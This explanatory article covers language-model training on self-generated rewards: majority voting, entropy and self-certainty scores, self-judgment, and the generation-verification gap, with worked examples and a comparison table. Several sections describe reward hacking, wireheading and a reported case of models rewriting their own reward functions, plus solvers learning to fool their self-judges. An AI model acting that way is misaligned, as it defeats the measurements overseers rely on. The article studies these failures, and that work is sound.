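# Learning agents that score themselves: self-evaluation, intrinsic rewards and the risk of gaming one's own metric

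## What it means for an agent to score itself

A self-scoring agent is a machine-learning system that rates its own attempts at a task. The rating may come from a formula, a separate model, or the agent itself when a second prompt asks it for a grade. Engineers can use these ratings to pick the best of several attempts or to train the agent, so that it keeps changing without anyone else grading its work. The idea is older than language models, and researchers were giving internal rewards to simple simulated agents by the early 1990s. Language models have made it more urgent because external ratings are becoming scarce. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that human supervision is expensive and becomes harder to obtain once a model matches the experts who would supply it.

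An agent that trains on its own ratings can raise them either by doing better work or by producing whatever the rater overrates. A training chart shows the ratings rising in both cases.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and feedback. In the standard picture, laid out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent acts in an environment by following a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A robot in a maze might get 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

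In a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by randomly drawing one token after another. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and rollouts on the same problem can end in different answers because the drawing is random. The reward is a number given to the whole rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. For mathematics problems, a program checked the model's final answer against the known correct one.

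After scoring comes the update: the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that some rollouts become more probable and others less. A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard to push, since on an easy problem every rollout earns a 1. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the policy usually does from the same starting point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way to estimate it. Sample a group of G rollouts for one question, score each, and compute

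Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and std is the standard deviation within the group. This is the group-relative advantage. For each rollout there is a direction in which to move the parameters that would make that rollout more likely. The update multiplies each direction by the rollout's advantage and adds them all up. Practical versions also cap the size of each step and penalise drift away from a reference model.

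The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the algorithm can encourage some rollouts only by discouraging others. If every rollout earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula works with rewards from any source. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) kept it unchanged but replaced the answer check with a measure of the model's own confidence.

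### Three things called intrinsic reward

Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish extrinsic rewards, which define the task and express what the designer wants, from intrinsic rewards, which are meant to help the agent learn (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, 2020). Psychologists use the same words differently (*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, 2022). In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic reward" now refers to three quite different things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

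Curiosity bonuses are the oldest form of self-scoring. In many tasks the extrinsic reward is zero almost everywhere, so an agent can wander for a long time without feedback. The designer therefore adds a formula that rewards exploration. In Murphy's example, the agent receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward, and the bonus is large when the agent has rarely tried a given action in a given situation. Other formulas reward surprise or errors in the agent's own predictions. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) sorts the field by surprise, novelty and skill learning. A curiosity bonus guides where the agent looks next but doesn't measure how well it has done the task, so a robot that enters a new room and finds nothing there still receives the bonus.

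A learned reward function is trained so that an agent learning from it ends up with as much extrinsic reward as possible. Zheng and colleagues had a neural network produce the reward and judged the network by what agents achieved over a "lifetime" of many episodes. Each lifetime began with a random policy, so only the reward function carried over from one to the next. On their account, this kind of reward stores knowledge about what to strive for, while a policy stores knowledge about how to act.

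A language model that scores itself has to estimate how good its own answer is. He and colleagues divide the usual methods into two groups. Certainty-based rewards measure the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to tokens, while ensemble-based rewards measure how much several rollouts agree. A more direct method is to have the model write down a grade for its own answer and use that grade as its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses this method in an experiment.

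These schemes should be judged mainly by where outside information enters. A curiosity bonus usually sits beside an extrinsic reward, which can correct it. A learned reward function is trained using the extrinsic reward. A language model's self-assessment, in its pure form, has no extrinsic reward to correct or train it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, defines purely intrinsic rewards as those with no target answer, environment outcome or human-grounded evaluator to anchor the score. This makes the methods easy to run on unlabelled problems, but it also means that nothing inside the training loop flags when they go wrong.

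A self-score can have uses other than reward. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, trace how estimates of a language model's uncertainty began as a diagnostic for finished answers. Newer systems use them to decide when to call a tool or reason for longer, and as training rewards. A flawed confidence measure gives some wrong readings when used as a diagnostic, but the risk is greater when it is used as a reward, because training then pulls the model towards the outputs the measure overrates.

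### What the designer wants and what the code computes

Africa and Ting distinguish the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the implemented reward, which depends only on what the system can observe. If a model grades its own summaries, the intended reward is the quality of each summary, and the implemented reward is the number the model writes down, which is all that training acts on.

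A label is outside information about whether an attempt was good, such as a correct answer, a human rating or the outcome of a task, while a pseudo-label is an answer that the system treats as correct based on the model's own outputs. The best-known method for using pseudo-labels comes from *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning. The program samples many answers to a problem, treats the most frequent one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. The remaining code is the same as it would be with a real answer key.

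Reward hacking is the general term for cases where the implemented reward rises and the intended one does not. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) expresses the mismatch as a gap, r* − r̃, between the true objective r* and the proxy r̃ used in training. It defines hacking as what happens when optimisation systematically moves probability towards outputs that score high on r̃ while r* gets worse. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball, and so may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The code in that case works as written, but its author chose the wrong behaviour to reward.

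In reward tampering, the agent influences the reward process itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives about the world. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an agent that gets software updates wirelessly from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always gives it the maximum reward. In wireheading, the most direct form of tampering, the agent sets its own reward signal. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode so often that they neglected food and sleep.

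Researchers use these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function, whereas Wang and colleagues list tampering as one level of reward hacking. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of hacking and use the word for any manipulation of the measurement. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for behaviour in training and calls similar behaviour in deployment "specification gaming". It is most convenient to nest the terms, treating tampering as a kind of hacking and wireheading as a kind of tampering. This also preserves the practical difference that Africa and Ting stress, which is that a badly specified reward calls for a better specification, while tampering calls for a system in which the agent has no control over its reward.

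Tampering has been observed in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes models that were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then rewrote their own reward functions, without being trained to do so. They did this in under one per cent of cases, and the review stresses how artificial the training was. A model whose reward is the grade it gives itself does not need to rewrite its reward function, because the designer has already let it set its reward each time it writes a grade.

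### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 15 and produces eight rollouts. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The training program doesn't have the correct answer, so it uses the majority answer, 12, as the pseudo-label and scores each rollout by whether it agrees.

Five rollouts therefore earn 1 and three earn 0. The group mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. Each 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, about +0.77. Each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484, about −1.29. (These figures divide by eight inside the standard deviation. Dividing by seven, the other common convention, gives +0.72 and −1.21; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice.) The same rollouts look very different with the true answer as the target:

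| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward, majority vote | Advantage, majority vote | Reward, true label | Advantage, true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

The majority vote makes the wrong answer, 12, more likely and the correct answer, 15, less likely. Only the 9 gets the correct reward. After the update, the next eight rollouts might contain seven 12s and one 15. The average self-score would then have risen from 0.63 to 0.88, while accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.13. If all eight rollouts later answer 12, the self-score is perfect and every advantage is zero, so this problem no longer gives the agent any signal to correct its error.

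One reason real training often goes better than this is that wrong answers tend to vary. Zuo and colleagues tracked a small mathematics model on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition. At the start, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of all answers, so even when it was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly got no reward. Suppose the eight answers in the earlier example were instead two 12s, one 15 and five other wrong answers, all different. The vote would still choose 12 and the correct answer, 15, would still get no reward, but five of the eight rewards would match the true label instead of one. The 92% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the model solved only about 13% of the problems in a single attempt, so a rule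 that never gave a reward would have been right roughly 87% of the time.

The other reason is that each training update usually adds up the contributions from a whole batch of problems and applies the sum to parameters they all share. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a given problem comes from that problem's own contribution. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimated that the majority-vote update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of these, because the contributions from other problems outweighed the wrong one. This works only while the errors are unrelated. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a rule common to all the problems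 ruined it. A misconception that recurs across problems causes this second kind of error, which can't be detected from the model's own votes.

The vote in the example is computed only from the model's answers, so counting them cannot show that 15 is right. He and colleagues conclude that rewards of this type sharpen the model by amplifying preferences it already has, which helps where those preferences are correct and does damage where they are not. Yet Zuo and colleagues raised their model's score on the AIME problems from 12.9% to 40.2% without labels. Either the model already tended towards many correct answers that single attempts often missed, or training on some problems helped it solve others. Whether a rising self-score is a good sign depends on which of these is happening, and for how long.

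## Choosing how the agent scores its own work

A designer without an answer key has to choose something else for the training program to reward. The options differ in how much they depend on something outside the model. A certainty score uses only the probabilities the model already computes. A vote among the model's answers also needs a rule for deciding when two answers match. Self-judgment needs a written standard and usually some human examples. The option that depends most on something outside the model is a program that runs the agent's code or checks its proof, so the model's own judgment doesn't affect the score. Outside support usually takes more effort to set up, but it makes the score harder to raise without doing better work.

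### Certainty scores

A certainty score adds up or averages the model's confidence over an answer. The model is confident when nearly all the probability for the next token falls on one entry in its vocabulary, and unsure when the probability is spread over many. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. It also works on any text, including essays and programs that have no single final answer.

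Intuitor, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses a score called self-certainty:

self-certainty(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V · pₜ(v))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer y, V is the size of the vocabulary, pₜ is the model's distribution at token t, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The score is zero when pₜ equals U at every position in the answer. Because the formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, the score depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to the thousands of tokens it would never produce.

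Zhao and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with seven attempts at each. The larger, 3-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on the MATH500 test, compared with 63.6% after the same training with real answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it improved from 9.3% to 15.3%, but scored 8.5% after training with real answers. The smaller model's rise from 9% to 53% on MATH500 is weaker evidence of improved mathematical ability, because before training the model mostly produced repetitive nonsense in the test's chat format.

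The designer must also decide whether the changing model or a frozen copy of it computes the score. In one experiment, the policy learned to exploit a frozen copy after about 100 updates. It appended an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its self-certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. The changing model's score remained reliable in the same experiment, but He and colleagues found that every intrinsic method they tested eventually declined.

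Entropy is the more familiar measure of uncertainty. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried two versions of it as a reward, under the name EM-RL:

token-level: r(y) = −Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

trajectory-level: r(y) = Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)

The token-level reward uses the whole distribution at each step and is highest when the model is confident at every step. The trajectory-level reward uses only the tokens the model sampled and equals the log-probability of the full answer. Both are sums over tokens, so an extra token can lower the reward but never raise it, which gives short answers an advantage. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens removes this advantage.

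They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, with four attempts at each. The token-level reward raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%, and over two coding benchmarks from 22.3% to 27.0%. Group-relative training on the same prompts with real answers and tests reached 42.1% and 25.4%. They used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, so the comparison isn't entirely free of outside help.

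The same experiments show where certainty fails as a score. On Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that is weaker at mathematics, the token-level reward raised the MATH score only from 40.6% to 41.0%, while training with labels raised it to 52.0%. When the model had to predict what a particular person would value in a new situation, accuracy stayed at about 66% under every version. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method suits tasks where confidence already correlates with correctness, which is not the case for predicting another person's values.

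Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the token-level reward divided by the answer's length, in a method called RENT. Their most useful contribution is a set of controls. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, RENT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 11.0% to 27.0%. Rewarding the model for putting its answer in the required format raised the score to 15.6%, as did assigning rewards by coin flip. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored about 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards and 57.7% with RENT, so roughly a third of RENT's average gain required no information about confidence.

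RENT trained on the test questions, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On GSM8K, the same model gained only half a point, but it started at 90.6% and had little room to improve. A weaker model from Mistral went from 38.1% to 49.2%.

Averaging confidence over a whole answer may also obscure the most informative tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens tracked accuracy best, while confidence early in the answer was of little use. RLSF, another method in He and colleagues' survey of formulas, uses only the tokens of the final answer and measures the gap in probability between the two most likely choices. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding mean self-certainty can sustain improvement, and proposes ranking the token scores and comparing them across responses.

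The simplest certainty score is the probability of the whole answer, p(y) = Πₜ pₜ(yₜ). Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, arrived at it by asking what majority voting does to a model. A vote moves probability towards the most common answer. They replaced the vote with a direct objective, which their method RLSC tries to maximise:

F = Σ_y p(y)²

This is the chance that two independent attempts are identical, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same thing. It matches voting only loosely, because two solutions that reach 15 in different words agree in a vote but count as different outputs here.

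With 16 samples per question and at most 20 training steps, RLSC raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, where the gain amounts to four more problems out of 30. These gains are hard to credit entirely to confidence. Li and colleagues note that the untrained model often failed to function properly in their test. Their preferred loss also weights each response by its probability, p(y), plus a small constant such as 0.1. If a response has 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, p(y) is about 10⁻²³, so for long answers the constant makes up nearly all of the weight.

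### Agreement scores

An agreement score compares several attempts at the same problem. The simplest is the majority vote that Zuo and colleagues use in TTRL. In symbols, the reward for the attempt with final answer aᵢ is

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ is the most common answer among a₁, …, a_N, and rᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The extra computation goes into sampling. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 attempts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. The method also needs a program that can find the final answer in each attempt and tell whether two answers are equal. This is easy when the answer is a number but hard when it is an essay or a program, since two correct programs can differ in every line.

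Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, from 26.8% to 35.0%. As with RENT, the models trained on the unlabelled test questions. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's single attempts were more accurate on average than the starting model's votes, because the program takes a new vote as the model changes, so the pseudo-labels improve too.

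*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can be wrong. Sometimes the model would favour the correct answer over many attempts, but an unlucky sample puts another answer ahead. Drawing more attempts fixes this. In other cases the model's favourite answer is wrong, and more attempts only make that answer more likely to win the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then reinforces a popular wrong answer, which earns the reward and gains vote share with each round.

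The vote also throws information away. If 33 of 64 attempts give 12 and 31 give 15, the program treats the 15s exactly as it would a single stray guess. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally shows that a vote can't carry more information about the true reward than the full set of answers.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, soften the vote and extend it beyond numbers. Their method, EMPO, sorts G attempts into clusters with the same meaning and rewards each attempt with its cluster's share:

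rᵢ = |C(yᵢ)| / G

where C(yᵢ) is the cluster that contains attempt yᵢ. Two answers share a meaning if each implies the other. For mathematics, text-matching rules are enough to build the clusters, and for free-form answers a small separate language model can do it. That helper never rates an answer as right or wrong, but it does bring in outside knowledge about which wordings are equivalent.

EMPO also skips questions on which the model's answers vary too much or almost all agree. Answers that vary widely are unreliable, and training on near-unanimous ones teaches the model little and encourages overconfidence. The conference version of *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7% to 51.6%. A general Qwen model trained on free-form questions from physics, economics and other fields rose from 32.1% to 50.1%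 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

No method wins consistently in side-by-side comparisons. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison on one model, entropy averaged 57.7%, majority voting 55.9% and self-certainty 55.5%. Entropy's lead comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems, and without it majority voting is ahead by a fraction of a point. In *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller mathematics model on separate problems. Majority voting came first with an average of 38.1%, followed by entropy at 35.7% and self-certainty at 34.8%. The model averaged 33.2% before training, and training with real answers raised that to 38.3%. Majority voting is the safer default for short answers that a program can compare, while certainty measures are more useful where no such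 comparison is possible.

### The eight answers again

In the earlier example, five of the eight rollouts ended in 12, two ended in the correct answer, 15, and one ended in 9. To compare a certainty score with the vote, suppose the program averages the log probabilities of each rollout's last three tokens. This is the trajectory-level score per token, restricted to the end of the answer. Values closer to zero mean more confidence. The probabilities below are invented. For a rollout ending in 12, the score is (ln 0.9 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.5)/3, or about −0.44.

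| Final answer | Rollouts | Last three token probabilities | Certainty score | Advantage, certainty | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, cluster share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.76 | +0.77 | +0.76 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 | −0.21 | +1.01 | −1.29 | −1.07 |
| 9 (wrong) | 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.11 | +1.77 | −1.29 | −1.68 |

The vote and the certainty score disagree about every rollout. The certainty score makes the popular wrong answer less likely and the correct one more likely, so it does better than the vote on those two answers. But it most strongly reinforces the 9, a wrong answer that the model gave only once, with high confidence. Huang and colleagues describe how votes can reward a wrong consensus and how confidence measures can reward rare wrong answers.

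EMPO's cluster share gives the correct answer a reward of 2/8, while the vote gives it 0. But 12 has the larger cluster, so the correct answer's advantage is still negative after the program subtracts the group mean. With partial credit, training still discourages a minority answer, though less strongly than with the vote.

With other invented probabilities, the certainty score could have agreed with the vote or ranked 15 highest. The eight rollouts don't show which score to trust, since both only reflect the model's existing preferences.

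### Self-judgment

Votes and probabilities don't directly measure whether an answer is helpful, clear or well argued, but the designer can have the model itself judge these qualities. *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this approach, called SIRLC. The model answers a question, then is given a second prompt to evaluate its answer, and that evaluation becomes the reward. The method relies on the claim that evaluating a text is easier than writing it, even for small models. SIRLC raised average accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 31.2% to 37.1%.

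Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, turned self-judgment into a repeating cycle. They began with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written instructions and responses. They added 1,630 examples of how to grade a response, keeping only grades whose order matched human rankings. Each round then runs as follows:

1. A fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
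2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each response three times, and the program averages the grades. The rubric awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a short justification before the score.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discards ties.
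5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model, makes the better response of each pair more likely relative to the worse one.
6. The updated model starts the next round as both writer and grader.

This takes more compute than a vote over short answers, because the model writes twelve judgments for every prompt in addition to the four responses. The first self-graded round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

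The main result came from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model trained only on human examples won 9.94% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 15.38% after one round of self-grading and 20.44% after two. The model's grades also came closer to human rankings as it trained. Yuan and colleagues still expected the effect to level off in real-world settings, and they saw no gain in mathematics or logical reasoning. They took this as a sign that the training mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

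This cycle used more outside information than its name suggests. Humans wrote the starting examples and supplied the rankings used to make the grading examples. Claude 2, another company's model, helped decide when to stop each training run. The final results show that GPT-4, also a language model, judged the responses increasingly favorably, which is weaker evidence than a rise in correct answers.

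A model trained this way also contains a second judge. DPO implicitly defines a reward for every response:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model it started from and β is a constant. The reward is high for a response that training has made more likely. If self-grading worked as intended, this implicit reward and the model's written grades would usually be higher for the same response.

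Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the procedure with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the two judges disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as they would by chance. On new pairs, the disagreement rate rose slightly over three rounds, from 49.5% to 52.5%. When two judges disagree about which of two responses is better, one must be wrong, so at a disagreement rate of 50% their average accuracy can't exceed 75% and may be far lower.

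Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier rounds contained bad preference labels, or that the model's grading didn't improve as expected because nothing trained it directly. To fix this, they train the two judges to agree and use only the pairs on which the judges do. This beat standard self-rewarding in their tests, but two judges inside one model can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a person. Their finding also comes from a much smaller model than Llama 2 70B and may not carry over. Comparing the two judges is still an easy check for anyone planning to use self-grades as a reward.

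### When checking is easy

Self-judgment is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, but checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes one line of arithmetic. Integration is similar, because one can check a proposed integral by differentiating it.

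*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method now known as RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the problems, and a frozen copy marked each solution correct or incorrect without a reference answer. The copy received only the final answer, so persuasive explanations couldn't influence its marking.

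The wording of the judging prompt decided the outcome on Countdown. The researchers tried four prompts and compared the judge's decisions with those of an ordinary program that checked the arithmetic. Early in training, the judge rejected almost all wrong solutions under every prompt, so testing it before training would not have shown which prompts the solver could exploit. Under the three less explicit prompts, the solver later found ways to get wrong solutions accepted, and its self-score rose above its true score. Under the most explicit prompt, training closely followed a run that used the checking program as its reward, and both gained about 20% over the starting model.

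On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, but the solver kept improving. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that scattered reward errors do much less damage than systematic ones. In another experiment, the model practised on problems it wrote itself and then scored 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an 8% improvement over the starting model, and the score was one point above GPT-4o's. Performance then levelled off, probably because the judge never improved.

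A judge can be weaker than the solver it trains. A Qwen model trained with GPT-4o marking its answers improved from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same test. Simonds and colleagues also found GPT-4o harder to fool than the small Qwen judge. They leave open whether, as models improve, their ability to exploit judges will grow faster than judges' ability to catch the exploits.

A certainty score depends on both the answer and the model's parameters, so training can raise the score without changing the answer. Running code or a proof checker avoids this problem. A proof checker's verdict depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, so it still rejects a false proof even if training makes the model more certain of it. A language model used as a judge falls in between. Freezing it stops training from changing its standards, but it still interprets text, and the solver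 can search for text that it misreads.

Designers can combine the two. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a tool check to the majority vote, so evidence from the tool can override a popular wrong answer. Simonds and colleagues propose giving the judge tools that the solver lacks, such as the ability to run code. A check can still miss errors if its specification is incomplete or wrong. For example, a program can pass every supplied test and fail on an untested input, and a valid formal proof may prove a statement that doesn't capture the original question.

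### Matching the score to the task

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Much of it comes from the Qwen family, which did better than Llama under both entropy rewards and voting. The table gives starting points, and a designer should test the chosen score on their own model before training.

| Task | Suggested self-score | What it needs from outside | Main weakness |
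|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or multiple choice with short final answers | Majority vote | A program that extracts and compares answers | Rewards a wrong answer if it is the most popular |
| Short free-form answers with varied wording | Semantic clusters | A rule or small model that recognises equivalent meanings | Shares the vote's weakness, and clustering adds errors |
| Longer reasoning or code with no tests, on subjects the model knows well | Token-level entropy or self-certainty | Access to token probabilities | Rewards confident mistakes |
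| General instructions, advice and writing | Graded self-judgment with a rubric | Human examples and some human rankings to check the grades | The model's internal judges may disagree, and gains may saturate |
| Puzzles, integrals and other problems that are easy to check | Self-verification with an explicit prompt | A carefully tested judging prompt, ideally with tools | The solver may learn to fool the judge |
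| Code with good tests, or formal proofs | Run the tests or the proof checker | Tests or a formal statement of the problem | Misses whatever the specification leaves out |
| Predicting a particular person's values | No self-score; use labels from that person | Human answers | Labels are slow and expensive to collect |

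## Checking whether a self-score can teach the agent anything

A model that trains on its own ratings learns no facts that it didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which reworking a signal can't add information about its source. Yet several of the methods above raised accuracy without labels. The usual explanation is that a model can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, so training can use its judgment to improve its answers. Training on self-scores is useful only if the model has this advantage, which a designer can check before training begins.

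### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this explanation into a measurement. A generator f writes answers and a verifier g scores them. For self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Let u be the true quality of an answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let J(f) be the average of u over the generator's answers. The scores then reweight the answers:

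f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(score of y)

A typical weight w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 below it, which simply discards the low-scoring answers. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

In the eight-answer example, a filter based on the majority vote keeps the five 12s. Accuracy drops from 0.25 to 0, so the gap is −0.25. With the invented certainty scores from the previous section, the gap depends on the threshold. Keeping the three most confident attempts leaves the 9 and both 15s, for an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of +0.42. Keeping only the most confident attempt leaves the 9, which is wrong, so the gap is −0.25 again.

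For a single problem, the definition reduces to

gap = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average run over the model's own attempts. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the weights go up with correctness. A verifier that gives every attempt the same weight has a gap of zero, even if the model is excellent at the task.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap above 0.01. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement on that problem, then averages the results.

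They measured both on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and scored each answer once. In one version, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned before giving a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict, or it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

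On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method, although they could solve some of the problems. For larger models, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation when the models scored answers out of ten. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount. The slope differs between model families, and the absolute gap shows no such trend.

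They also paired generators with other models as verifiers. Stronger verifiers widened the gap and stronger generators narrowed it, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. A model that improves at both generating and verifying doesn't automatically become better at correcting itself.

Two other tasks show where the gap disappears. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and the sudoku puzzles used a four-by-four grid. The figures are for the Qwen2 family, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

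| Parameters | Factual questions: accuracy | Factual questions: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | +0.04 | 0.6 | +0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | +0.79 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | +0.28 | 8.8 | +16.99 |

A model that doesn't know who won an election gains little by looking at its answer again, since checking the fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but only the largest models benefited from checking their own, so a check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but little checked sudoku.

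The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the models' own filtered answers to school word problems. The rate was about the same for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers became less varied, and later versions were less likely to find the right answer even once in many attempts at a problem, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and filtered them out.

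Measuring the gap separately from training also exposes a false gain. After one round of self-improvement, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were more accurate than their filtered answers had been, but Song and colleagues traced the extra accuracy to formatting. The models had learned to put their answers where the marking program checked for them.

Combining different checks can widen the gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, filtering answers by the probability it gave to "Correct" gained 5.3 points, and filtering by its marks out of ten gained 2.8. Keeping only answers that passed both filters gained 7.7 points. The two methods made partly different mistakes, even though the same model did all the scoring.

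### What sharpening saves

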